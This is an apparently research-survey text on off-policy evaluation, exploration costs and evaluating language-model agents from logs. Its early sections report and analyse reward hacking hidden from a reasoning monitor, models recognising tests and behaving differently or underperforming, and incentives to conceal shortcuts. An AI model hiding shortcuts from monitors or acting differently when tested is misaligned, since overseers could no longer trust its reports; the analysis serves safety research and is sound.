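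Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

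If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the drop in suspicious words would then have come from the model still mentioning shortcuts, but more vaguely or briefly.

A simple example shows why this happens, and why evaluability training needn't have the same effect. Suppose a model can't solve a task honestly, but a shortcut earns a reward of 10, with a penalty of 4 for mentioning it. The model gets 10 for taking the shortcut silently, 6 for taking it openly and 0 for not taking it, so training favours taking it silently.

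Suppose instead that the penalty is 0.04 times the squared error of an evaluator that reads the reasoning to predict the reward. If the model hides the shortcut, the evaluator predicts 0, the squared error is 100 and the model's score is 10 − 4 = 6. If the model mentions it, the evaluator predicts 10, the error is zero and the score is 10. Training now favours mentioning the shortcut, because an evaluability penalty depends on the evaluator's mistakes rather than on what the evaluator can see, as Google's did.

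This advantage disappears when the evaluator can predict the reward without being told about the shortcut. If an honest solution would also earn 10, the evaluator can predict 10 in every case, and the model has no reason to disclose the shortcut. The model also has no reason to disclose a shortcut it takes every time, because the evaluator will learn to expect the reward. An evaluability penalty therefore encourages a model to disclose a shortcut only when the disclosure helps to predict the logged reward. It doesn't encourage disclosure of the most worrying shortcuts, which earn the same reward as honest work because the grader can't tell the two apart.

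A developer might also combine the two penalties, for instance by subtracting reward whenever a monitor finds something suspicious. The agent would then again have an incentive to hide suspicious behaviour, and whether the evaluability penalty outweighed that incentive would depend on their relative sizes.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when someone is testing it could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts and found that leading language models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the benchmark and tested 12 models. Given one transcript of a test and one of real use, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. Within each of the three commercial model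 families, the newest model did best.

These results measure what models can do when asked directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The models also made many mistakes. In a separate comparison of six models, about half of their answers classed real conversations as tests. A model that made such mistakes and behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also behave well in much of its real use.

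*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also emphasises that recognising a test is different from acting on it or mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. But under a cautious scoring rule, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model had noticed. The internal signal was also a poor predictor of which responses would mention a test.

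The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Heidari and colleagues review one study in which mentioning a test had little effect on open reasoning models, another in which it made a model refuse more requests, and a third in which reasoning about being in a test reduced covert misbehaviour. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

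Recognising an evaluation can lower a model's measured result as well as raise it. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a simulation because it realises its actions have no real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities. A penalty on squared error would discourage both kinds of mismatch if training included returns from real deployment.

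Even then, a co-trained evaluator could correct for the difference. If an agent always earns 90 in tests and 60 in real use, the evaluator can learn to subtract 30. The penalty would be zero, and the agent would have no reason to stop treating tests differently. The evaluator's estimate would be right, but a safety team that read the test transcripts would be misled about how the agent behaves in real use.

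These studies show that language models have an ability that this kind of deception would require. But none of the models described here was trained with a penalty on an evaluator's error, so the studies don't show whether evaluability training would lead models to use that ability.

### What a direct test would measure

Deshmukh and colleagues didn't test their agents for deception. They measured returns and estimation errors, including in the open-field experiment, but agents using a private code could still do well on both. A direct test would be to train agents with and without the penalty, then compare each agent's behaviour in the assessment positions with its behaviour in slightly altered copies. If only the penalised agents acted differently in the exact assessment positions, the penalty would be the likely cause.

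The same experiment could show whether people are misled. Volunteers would watch the assessments and rank the agents by expected performance in deployment. If the evaluator ranked penalised agents accurately but the volunteers ranked them less accurately than they ranked ordinary agents, the training would have made the agents easier for one program to evaluate but harder for people.

Researchers could also track how often language models behave misleadingly over the course of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more or less common. In evaluability training, this method might separate the effect of the error penalty from that of the task reward. Without this separation, a developer in the ticket example who saw agents closing unsolved tickets might blame the penalty when nearly all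 of the pressure came from the reward.

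## Agents whose own logs can be used to evaluate other policies

People may also want to use an agent's own logs to evaluate other policies. If the agent always takes action A, its logs are little help in evaluating a policy that takes action B. The agent could avoid this problem by occasionally choosing B at random, but if B is worse, the agent gets less reward each time it does so.

### Random choices and recorded propensities

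A common safeguard is an *exploration floor*, a minimum probability with which the agent takes each available action. When each episode has one decision, a floor of 0.05 limits every importance weight to 20, so the logs provide some evidence about any policy that chooses among the same actions.

The agent also needs to record the propensity of each action when it makes the decision. Suppose half of a service's users are new and half are regular. B succeeds with 40% of new users and 80% of regular ones, so always choosing B would succeed 60% of the time. If the agent shows B to 10% of new users and 1% of regular ones, B's success rate in the logs is only 44%, because most of the users who saw B were new. Weighting each case by the inverse of its recorded propensity gives the right answer on average, even if the logs don't show which users were new. An analyst could also correct the figure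 by looking at the two groups separately, but only if the logs do show this.

Standard learning algorithms don't guarantee useful propensities. Liang and Bojinov (2023), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that the precision of a comparison depends mainly on the action with the fewest observations, so a designer has to impose some exploration. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms deterministically take the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Thompson sampling randomises, picking each action with the probability that it is best given the data so far, but that probability can fall towards zero.

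A floor on each action's probability helps less when episodes are long. Suppose an agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.95 at each of 20 steps and the alternative with probability 0.05. Then 10,000 of its logs are worth about 190 fresh runs for evaluating a policy that departs from the agent's preference at one particular step, and about half a run for a policy that departs from it at three. Floors also become impractical when there are many actions, because they can't add up to more than 1. With 10,000 items to recommend, a floor of 0.0001 would force the agent to choose uniformly at random.

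### What exploration costs

Suppose action A earns 0.1 more than action B on average, the variance of rewards is 0.25, and the agent makes 10,000 decisions. If it takes B 5% of the time, it loses 500 × 0.1 = 50 in total reward, and the estimate of B's mean has a standard error of √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. If it takes B 1% of the time, it loses 10 and the standard error is 0.05.

With m tries of B, the loss is 0.1m and the squared standard error is 0.25/m, so their product is always 0.025. Halving the standard error therefore means losing four times as much reward.

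When the gap between actions is smaller, each try loses less, but detecting the gap takes so many more tries that the total loss is greater. For B's standard error to be half the size of the gap, the agent needs 100 tries if the gap is 0.1, for a total loss of 10, and 10,000 tries if the gap is 0.01, for a total loss of 100.

*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) combines the two aims in one objective, the sum of the estimates' root mean squared error and the average reward lost per decision. If this objective is simplified to count only the error for B and weight both terms equally, the agent in the example should take B 8.6% of the time over 10,000 decisions, but only 1.8% of the time over a million. The number of times it takes B still rises, from about 860 to about 18,000.

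### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

The reward lost by not always taking the best action is called *regret*. A cleverer algorithm might seem able to learn about B while losing less reward, but Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, show that there is a limit. Let R be the expected regret and e the average absolute error in the estimated gap between two actions. For any way of choosing actions and any estimator, the worst case satisfies

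e × √R ≥ c

where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the number of decisions. The result covers problems in which the gap doesn't shrink towards zero as decisions accumulate.

The proof, in Simchi-Levi and Wang's *Online Appendix for "Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design"*, uses two problems that are hard to tell apart. All rewards are −1 or 1. A's average reward is ξ in both problems, while B's is 0 in the first and −2φ in the second, where φ is small.

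1. Only taking B can reveal which problem the agent faces. In the first problem each try loses ξ on average, so a regret of R allows R/ξ tries.
2. Each try provides at most 16φ²/3 units of information, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The total is at most 16φ²R/(3ξ).
3. Choose φ = √(3ξ/(32R)), which makes this total 1/2. With so little information, any method of guessing the problem will be wrong at least a quarter of the time in one of the two.
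4. The gaps in the two problems differ by 2φ. An estimate within φ of the true gap would identify the problem, so in one of them the estimate must miss by φ or more at least a quarter of the time. Its average error there is at least φ/4.

Since φ is proportional to 1/√R, reducing regret raises the minimum error. The constant is small. In the example where the agent takes B 5% of the time, the minimum is only about a tenth of a simple average's error, so the bound is a better guide to how fast error grows as regret falls than to the size of the error for a particular design.

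Algorithms built only to minimise regret do badly by this measure. Their regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of decisions, so in the worst case the squared error of estimates made from their logs can shrink no faster than one divided by that logarithm. Going from 10,000 decisions to 100 million doubles the logarithm, which might only halve the squared error. The same increase would cut the squared error by a factor of 10,000 for an agent that always explored 1% of the time.

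Simchi-Levi and Wang also designed an algorithm that matches the bound apart from logarithmic factors. With two actions, it randomises between them until it has ruled one out, then still takes the rejected action at decision t with probability 1/(2tᵅ), where the developer chooses α between 0 and 1. The table applies this schedule to the earlier example, leaving out the initial phase and using a simple average of B's rewards.

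| α | Tries of B in 10,000 decisions | Reward lost | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 670 | 67 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

A shrinking probability has a practical disadvantage that the bound doesn't reflect. With α = 0.5, the agent tries B about as often as it would with a fixed floor of 1%, but only 29 of the 100 tries come in the second half. If users' tastes change over time, the fixed floor provides more evidence about their current tastes from about the same number of tries.

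### Patient types, networks and richer feedback

*Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2024) extends the bound to a more realistic setting with M types of patient, where results for one type may reveal nothing about another. The squared error for the worst-estimated type, multiplied by regret, is at least proportional to M. If reaching a given accuracy for one type means giving up 50 units of reward, reaching it for ten similar types means giving up 500. The paper's algorithm achieves the best possible tradeoff up to a constant factor, and so does a version that adds noise to protect patients' privacy.

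Treating one person can also affect others, as vaccination does. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (Zhang and Wang) studies the tradeoff in this setting. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also allows rewards to change arbitrarily over time. In its bound, e × √R is at least proportional to the square root of the number of treatment arrangements considered. Giving everyone in a group the same treatment reduces this number, but the experiment then can't compare arrangements that treat members of a group differently.

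Wang and colleagues add exploration to an existing algorithm by mixing its choices with uniform random ones. If the algorithm would choose an arrangement with probability p and there are K arrangements, the new probability is

δ/K + (1 − δ)·p

The share δ equals t⁻ᵅ at decision t, so exploration declines over time. The recommended α is below 0.5, because above that the original algorithm's regret dominates, and a larger α would make estimates worse without reducing regret much. This wrapper is convenient because a developer can add an exploration floor without redesigning the agent.

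Two papers find similar limits in other problems. *Learning Peer Influence Probabilities with Linear Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always achieve the best rate for both regret and estimation error when learning how people influence one another. *Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback* (2026) gives a minimum regret for any procedure that reaches a chosen level of accuracy. Such a procedure has to leave some patients untreated even where treatment is better, to learn what happens without treatment, and has to treat some patients even where treatment is worse, to learn what happens with it.

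Recording more about each outcome can improve the tradeoff. In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) study systems that choose several items at once, such as a page of videos. If the system records the response to each item instead of only the total, estimates become more accurate and the regret of their algorithms stays of the same order. A developer should therefore check whether the logs could contain more detail before increasing exploration.

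*Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (Duan, Ma and Jiang, 2024) shows that if users are diverse enough, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward can have very low regret and still produce data for accurate estimates. It doesn't need to explore deliberately, because different actions suit different users and the logs therefore contain examples of each. But the proof assumes that rewards follow a linear model. An analyst who doesn't trust that model can't use importance sampling instead, because the agent would never have taken a different action for the same user.

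### Choosing a logging policy for one evaluation

A floor on action probabilities provides some evidence about many policies. If an analyst wants to evaluate only one policy and can collect new data, logging with a different policy can give a more accurate estimate than running the policy itself.

Suppose the target policy takes action A 99% of the time, for a reward of 1, and action B 1% of the time, for a reward of 100. Its value is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99. With 100 runs of the target policy, the typical error is about 1, because the estimate depends on how often B comes up. Suppose instead that the logging policy takes B 50.25% of the time. After weighting, each reward from A is 0.99 × 1/0.4975 = 1.99 and each reward from B is 0.01 × 100/0.5025 = 1.99, so a single run gives the exact answer.

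*Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) proves that such a perfect logging policy exists whenever all returns are positive and the environment is deterministic. Finding it requires knowing the value being estimated, but a rough approximation can still greatly reduce the variance. If the logging policy in the example took B 25% of the time, the variance would be 72 times lower than with ordinary runs.

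Their method is called *behaviour policy search*, after another name for the logging policy. It starts by logging data with the target policy, then gradually adjusts the logging policy to reduce the variance of the importance-sampling estimate. Actions that lead to large weighted returns become more common. On a small grid task, the resulting logging policy reduced mean squared error by 85% for a partly trained target policy and by 31% for a fully trained one, compared with running the target policy itself. The reduction was larger for the partly trained policy because its returns varied more.

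Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, replaced this gradual search with a formula whose terms can be learned from old logs. As Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) explain in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, the logging policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

π(a|s) · √q̂(s,a)

where q̂ is the average squared return after taking action a in situation s and following the target policy from then on. The agent should therefore favour actions that the target policy often takes and actions with large or unpredictable results. Goodall and colleagues use the same idea during training, where more accurate return estimates often helped agents learn faster and never made them clearly worse.

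The resulting logs are suited to evaluating one target policy and may be poor for evaluating others. These later methods even let the logging policy skip an action that the target policy would take, if the action's expected return is believed to be zero and so adds nothing to the target policy's value. If that belief is wrong, the logs contain no evidence that could correct it. A developer who expects people to ask about many different policies would do better to give every action a minimum probability.

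### Safety limits and inaccurate simulators

Behaviour policy search can be dangerous because large losses are as informative as large gains. If B in the example caused an accident with a reward of −100, the same formula would make the agent cause one in about half of its runs.

*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2025) therefore minimises the variance of the estimate while limiting the logging policy's expected cost. At every step, the expected cost from then on can exceed the target policy's by at most a chosen percentage. The target policy always meets this limit, so the best permitted logging policy can't give a higher variance than running the target policy itself.

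They set the percentage to zero and tested the method on grids with 1,000 and 27,000 situations. The table gives the average cost of an episode relative to running the target policy.

| Logging policy | 1,000 situations | 27,000 situations |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Liu and Zhang's method | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| Method with the cost limit | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Liu and Zhang's method was slightly more accurate per episode than the method with the limit, but its cost was much higher. To match the accuracy of 1,000 ordinary episodes, Liu and Zhang's method had a cost of 880, compared with 425 for the method with the limit. On five simulated robots, the method with the limit reduced the cost of reaching a given accuracy by 25% to 58%.

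These savings depend on informative actions not being the harmful ones. In the accident example, allowing no extra cost would stop the agent from taking B more than 1% of the time, so the best permitted logging policy would be the target policy itself, and accuracy would not improve. The limit also applies to average cost, which can stay low even if a rare disaster becomes more likely. The guarantee requires accurate cost estimates, so the researchers recommend running the target policy when there are too few old logs to estimate costs accurately.

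An inaccurate simulator can also make a carefully chosen logging policy worse than running the target policy itself. Suppose a simulator predicts a reward of 100 for B, but B really earns 1, the same as A. Every run of the target policy would then earn 1, so one run would give its value. A logging policy that took B half the time would produce weighted rewards of about 1.99 and 0.02, so an estimate from one run would typically be off by about 1.

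In *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) prepare for such errors by training the logging policy against an opponent. The opponent changes, within set limits, how the simulated environment responds to actions to make the variance as large as possible. The logging policy then changes to reduce this worst-case variance, and the two steps repeat.

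They tested the method on small random environments and an inventory-management task. Under the environment changes that hurt each logging policy most, variance rose more for two earlier methods, including that of Hanna and colleagues, than for ordinary runs. It rose least for the new method, which also had lower variance than ordinary runs in the same altered environment. The earlier methods may still have ended up no less accurate than ordinary runs, since their variance may have started much lower.

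Chen, Luo and colleagues also prove that the procedure approaches the best possible worst-case variance, but the guarantee is weak for long episodes because the error bound includes the largest possible ratio for one decision, raised to the power of twice the number of steps. With a ratio of 1.25 and 20 steps, this factor is about 7,500. The bound also includes the cube of the number of steps. The proof covers a simple class of policies rather than the neural networks used in the experiments.

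### Practice in health trials and web services

Some mobile-health trials already use exploration floors. HeartSteps, which encourages people to walk, and Oralytics, which encourages them to brush their teeth, use learning algorithms to decide when to send a message. Both keep the probability of sending a message from getting too close to 0 or 1, so that researchers can later estimate whether the messages helped.

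Such trials may need higher floors than a large website because they have less data. With 1,000 decisions and a reward variance of 0.25, a 5% floor guarantees only about 50 cases of each choice, so the standard error could be as high as 0.07. Limits of 20% and 80% guarantee about 200 cases, which keeps the standard error to about 0.035 or less. For trials that can't update their algorithm after every patient, the journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* gives a design that works with a few large batches.

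Web services that make the final choice by a random draw can easily record propensities, the probabilities with which they made each choice. The ad logs that Lefortier and colleagues studied included them. Some companies' advertising systems choose ads in several stages and have no logged propensities, and *Beyond IPS* (2026) develops model-based estimates for these systems. It proves that the policy with the highest estimate is worse than the best candidate by at most twice the largest estimation error among the candidates. For example, if every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, the chosen policy is at most 0.02 worse than the best one. But it is harder to show that the errors are this small without propensities.

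Recording propensities may still not be enough to make standard confidence intervals valid. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (Chen and Lu, 2026) simulates Thompson sampling with two equally good actions and 5,000 decisions. Across 20,000 simulations, the number of times the algorithm took the first action ranged from almost 0 to almost 5,000. The paper also proves that any algorithm with the lowest possible order of worst-case regret must sometimes be this erratic. An action's average reward may then not follow the normal distribution that standard intervals assume. A 5% floor on each action's probability would guarantee about 250 observations of each, but the number of observations above that minimum could still vary widely.

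### Who bears the cost of exploration

Exploration gives some people a worse action, while much of the benefit goes to future users. Wang and colleagues suggest considering this when deciding how much to explore. They recommend little exploration for critically ill patients, who need the treatment that currently looks best, and more for stable patients with mild symptoms.

Some actions should have no probability floor. If a treatment kills one in ten patients who would otherwise survive, a 1% floor over 10,000 decisions would cause about ten deaths. It is reasonable to exclude such a treatment, even though the logs then can't be used to evaluate policies that include it.

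Getting equally precise estimates for a small group requires exposing its members to more risk. Suppose a service has 9,000 users in one group and 1,000 in another. A 1% floor exposes everyone to the same risk, but it produces 90 tries in the larger group and only 10 in the smaller one, with standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.16. To get 100 tries in each, the service would have to explore with 1.1% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, making members of the smaller group nine times as likely to receive the worse action. The algorithm of Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi takes this second approach, running equally long trials for common and rare types of patient.

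Unstable allocation can also harm people whose work an agent recommends. Chen and Lu point out that it gives creators on a content platform unpredictable audiences, which may seem unfair and lead some to leave. In their model, if creators dislike this volatility enough, the platform does best to stop learning and divide traffic by a fixed rule.

A developer may explore too little even when the total benefits of exploring more outweigh the drawbacks. Evidence about policies the developer will never use is worth little to it, but could be valuable to researchers, competitors or an auditor. The developer bears the lost reward from gathering that evidence, so it has little reason to explore as much as they would want.

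## Language-model agents and their logs

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, such as a search query, a command or a reply to a customer. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually draws each one at random from probabilities that depend on everything before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the response's importance weight is a product of ratios, one per token.

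### How small differences between tokens add up

Suppose a response has T tokens, and the logarithm of each token's ratio is independently normal with standard deviation σ. The ratios have to average 1, so each logarithm must average −σ²/2. The logarithm of the whole weight is then normal with mean −Tσ²/2 and variance Tσ², which gives

d₂ = exp(Tσ²)

The effective sample size is therefore the number of logs multiplied by exp(−Tσ²). With σ = 0.05, the probabilities the two models assign to a token typically differ by about 5%. Over 1,000 tokens, the effective sample size is then about 8% of the number of logs, so 10,000 logs are equivalent to about 820 fresh runs. With σ = 0.1, it falls to 0.0045%, and the same logs are equivalent to less than half a run. For the effective sample size to be at least half the number of logs, σ would have to be below 0.026 for a response of 1,000 tokens and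 below 0.0026 for an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task.

The effective sample size can be even smaller with real ratios. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model in training with the slightly older copy that wrote its training data. When the logarithms of the ratios averaged −0.15, a normal distribution of logarithms would have given an effective sample size of 74% for single tokens, but the measured figure was below 50%. Later in training, the differences between the two models were concentrated on a small share of the tokens, which produces more extreme weights than a normal distribution would.

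### Missing probabilities and expensive grades

Often the analyst can't calculate the weights. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't let users look up the probability that a chat model would give a particular response. Among the companies that host openly available models, they found only one that reliably provided these probabilities. They used that company's probabilities to compare a model with itself, with the same instructions and a different random seed. Every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the logs.

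Recorded probabilities can be wrong too. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs in which the software changed how random the model's choices were but recorded the probabilities from before the change. The weights computed from those probabilities therefore didn't reflect how the model had chosen its words.

The text that an agent writes may also differ from the action that the software carries out. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. The agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there. That wasn't a permitted command, so the software replaced it with "go to cabinet 1". An action's propensity is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it, and there are far too many of those to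 list.

A developer may not need old responses to evaluate a new chatbot, because it can safely run the chatbot on old prompts without showing users the answers. Judging the answers often costs more than generating them, especially if experts have to read them. Running the system may still be the main problem if it is an agent that spends money or deletes files.

### Calibrating a cheap judge

Landesberg and Narayan's method is for cases where answers are cheap to generate but expensive to grade. The new model answers the logged prompts, and a cheap language model scores every answer. An expensive grader also scores a small share of the logging model's answers. The method uses that share to learn how to convert a cheap score and the answer's length into the expected expensive score. It includes length because language models often give higher scores to longer answers even when they are no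 better. The average converted score is the estimate of the new model's performance. For important decisions, the expensive grader also scores a small sample of the new model's answers, to check that the conversion is right on average for that model.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The logging model was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four systems were an identical copy, a larger model, the same model with different instructions, and a deliberately unhelpful version. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the expensive grader was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

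The method ordered 94% of model pairs correctly on average across all sample sizes and shares of expensive scores. With about 5,000 prompts and expensive scores for 5% of them, it ordered 99% correctly, for about $4 instead of $55. Checking 200 answers from each of the other four models would add about $1.80.

The method is probably less accurate at choosing between similar models, because four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful version. The cheap judge's unconverted scores also ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Conversion improved the estimated values more, cutting the typical error from 0.083 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because GPT-5 set the standard, the experiment doesn't show how closely the estimates would match people's opinions.

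Importance sampling on the logged answers did no better than guessing. The self-normalised estimate ordered 38% of pairs correctly. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80% but accuracy only to 47%. In the table, a logged answer counts as typical of a model if its per-token probability under that model is at or above the 10th percentile for the model's own answers.

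| Model | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Logged answers typical of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful version | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Smoothing makes the weights more equal, which raises the effective sample size without adding answers that the logs lack. If every weight were 1, the effective sample size would be 100%, but the estimate would be the logging model's average score. Anyone who trains an agent to have a high effective sample size should therefore calculate it from the raw weights. Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged answers only if at least 70% of them are typical of the new model, and only the identical copy met that threshold.

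Calibration can also fail. The converted scores for the unhelpful version were 0.31 too high, although the check on a sample of its answers detected this. In a test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. Unrepresentative labels can also bias the estimates. In an experiment where one side won about half of the comparisons, calibrating on a sample where it won only 30% made the estimates 0.14 too low.

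### Matching answers by similarity

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, also have the new model write fresh answers, but they correct the cheap judge differently. They start with answers from an older model that people have already graded, so the judge's error on each one is known. They then convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use *optimal transport*, a method for matching two collections at the lowest total distance, to weight the graded answers. In its simplest form, each new answer gives its share of the weight to the most similar graded answer. The estimate is

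V̂ = average judge score on the new answers + Σ wᵢ · (human gradeᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

This looks like a doubly robust estimate, but the weights come from similarity instead of probabilities. Suppose the judge gives the new model's answers an average of 0.70 and overrates only long answers, by 0.10. If 80% of the new answers resemble long graded ones, the estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. *Prediction-powered inference*, a standard method that weights all graded answers equally, would give 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 if half of the graded answers were long.

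The team estimated how often a model's answers would beat those of other models, using human preferences from RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. The table shows the average absolute error over ten repetitions. A combination of small language models judged the answers, except in the bottom row, where one large model judged them without any correction.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Chatbot Arena) |
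|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Optimal transport | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

Optimal transport had the lowest error in every column, but its error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a standard deviation of 0.077, so any one estimate could easily have been worse than the doubly robust one. The true response probabilities weren't available, so importance sampling and the doubly robust method had to use estimated weights, which put them at a disadvantage. When Xiang and colleagues represented answers by counts of words and phrases, the doubly robust method did best in one of four comparisons on Chatbot Arena and tied in another.

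The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar answers. This assumption may fail for factual questions, because an answer with one wrong digit closely resembles the correct answer. The method also handles only single answers so far, and the researchers leave longer interactions for future work.

### Simulating the environment's replies

Both methods still require running the new model. If the model is an agent that acts over many steps, running it requires knowing how a website or computer would respond to its actions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues replace the real environment with a simulator trained on old logs. After the agent chooses an action, the simulator generates a compressed version of the next page or message, which the agent reads before acting again. A separate part of the simulator predicts the reward.

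The simulator is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages. It produces each reply as a whole, whereas a language model would write the reply token by token, and an early mistake could cause later ones. Errors can still accumulate from one step of the task to the next.

The tests covered question answering with a search tool (HotpotQA), science experiments (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Each simulator learned from between 256 and 744 logged episodes, none produced by the agent under evaluation. To get policies of different quality, the team replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They compared each method's ranking of these policies with the ranking in the real environment. Across six comparisons, the simulator's average rank correlation was 0.82. The five older methods averaged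 between −0.61 and 0.48, partly because the importance weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

This test is easier than it looks, because more random actions nearly always make an agent worse. The standard version of fitted Q-evaluation automatically lowers its estimate as the share of random actions grows, and it had a correlation of about 0.9 in every comparison. Liu and colleagues recognised that this effect had nothing to do with the agent and removed it, after which the method's average correlation fell to 0.10. But simply predicting that agents with more random actions do worse would apparently have worked at least as well as the simulator.

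The estimated values were also far from the truth, as the table shows for two agents.

| Random actions | HotpotQA: true score | HotpotQA: estimate | ALFWorld: true success rate | ALFWorld: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.250 | 0.792 |
| 25% | 0.151 | 0.496 | 0.139 | 0.789 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.454 | 0.056 | 0.789 |
| 75% | 0.095 | 0.418 | 0.028 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.065 | 0.364 | 0.000 | 0.778 |

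An ALFWorld agent that never succeeded got an estimate of 0.778. One likely reason for such high estimates is that the team repeated successful episodes five times in the training data because the logs contained so few. The rankings could also be unstable. For the ALFWorld agent in the table, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across five repetitions, and the main reported figure comes from averaging the estimates before ranking them. At this stage the method might help a developer decide which agents to test first, but it can't show whether an agent is good enough to use.

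### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model they started from. The objective is

expected reward − η · D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the reference, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Fakoor and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting too far and perhaps losing some of its ability with language.

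The same penalty affects how much the reference model's logs are worth. D averages the logarithm of the weight over the new model's responses, and d₂ averages the weight itself. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so d₂ is at least exp(D). *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the resulting limit:

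effective sample size ≤ N / exp(D)

If D is 5, for example, the effective sample size is at most 0.7% of the logs. Evaluation with whole-response weights therefore requires a small D, but a small D isn't sufficient. Suppose one response in 1,000 from the new model is a million times more likely than under the reference model. This adds only about 0.014 to D but 1,000 to d₂, so the effective sample size is about 0.1% of the logs. If the rare response is harmful, the penalty barely discourages it, and the logs will probably contain no examples of it.

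The penalty also helps only if the logs came from the reference model or one very like it, and some developers no longer use it. Fakoor and colleagues set η to zero in all their experiments. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, also left it out, as several earlier projects had, because they found that it limited what the model could learn.

### Effective sample size during training

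Generating long responses is slow, so many systems for training language models have one copy of the model write responses while another copy learns from them. By the time the second copy learns from a response, the copy that wrote it may be several updates old. *PipelineRL* (2025) uses effective sample size to measure how much these responses differ from what the current model would write.

Huang and colleagues found that training collapsed soon after the effective sample size of whole responses did. Their method makes smaller updates when the effective sample size falls. If it falls to a quarter of its normal level, the update is half as large. On a mathematics test, a model trained this way scored 71.6% after 93 hours of processor time, compared with 72.0% after 134 hours for ordinary training. On a harder task where the model could use tools, training took about 40% of the usual time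 with no loss of accuracy.

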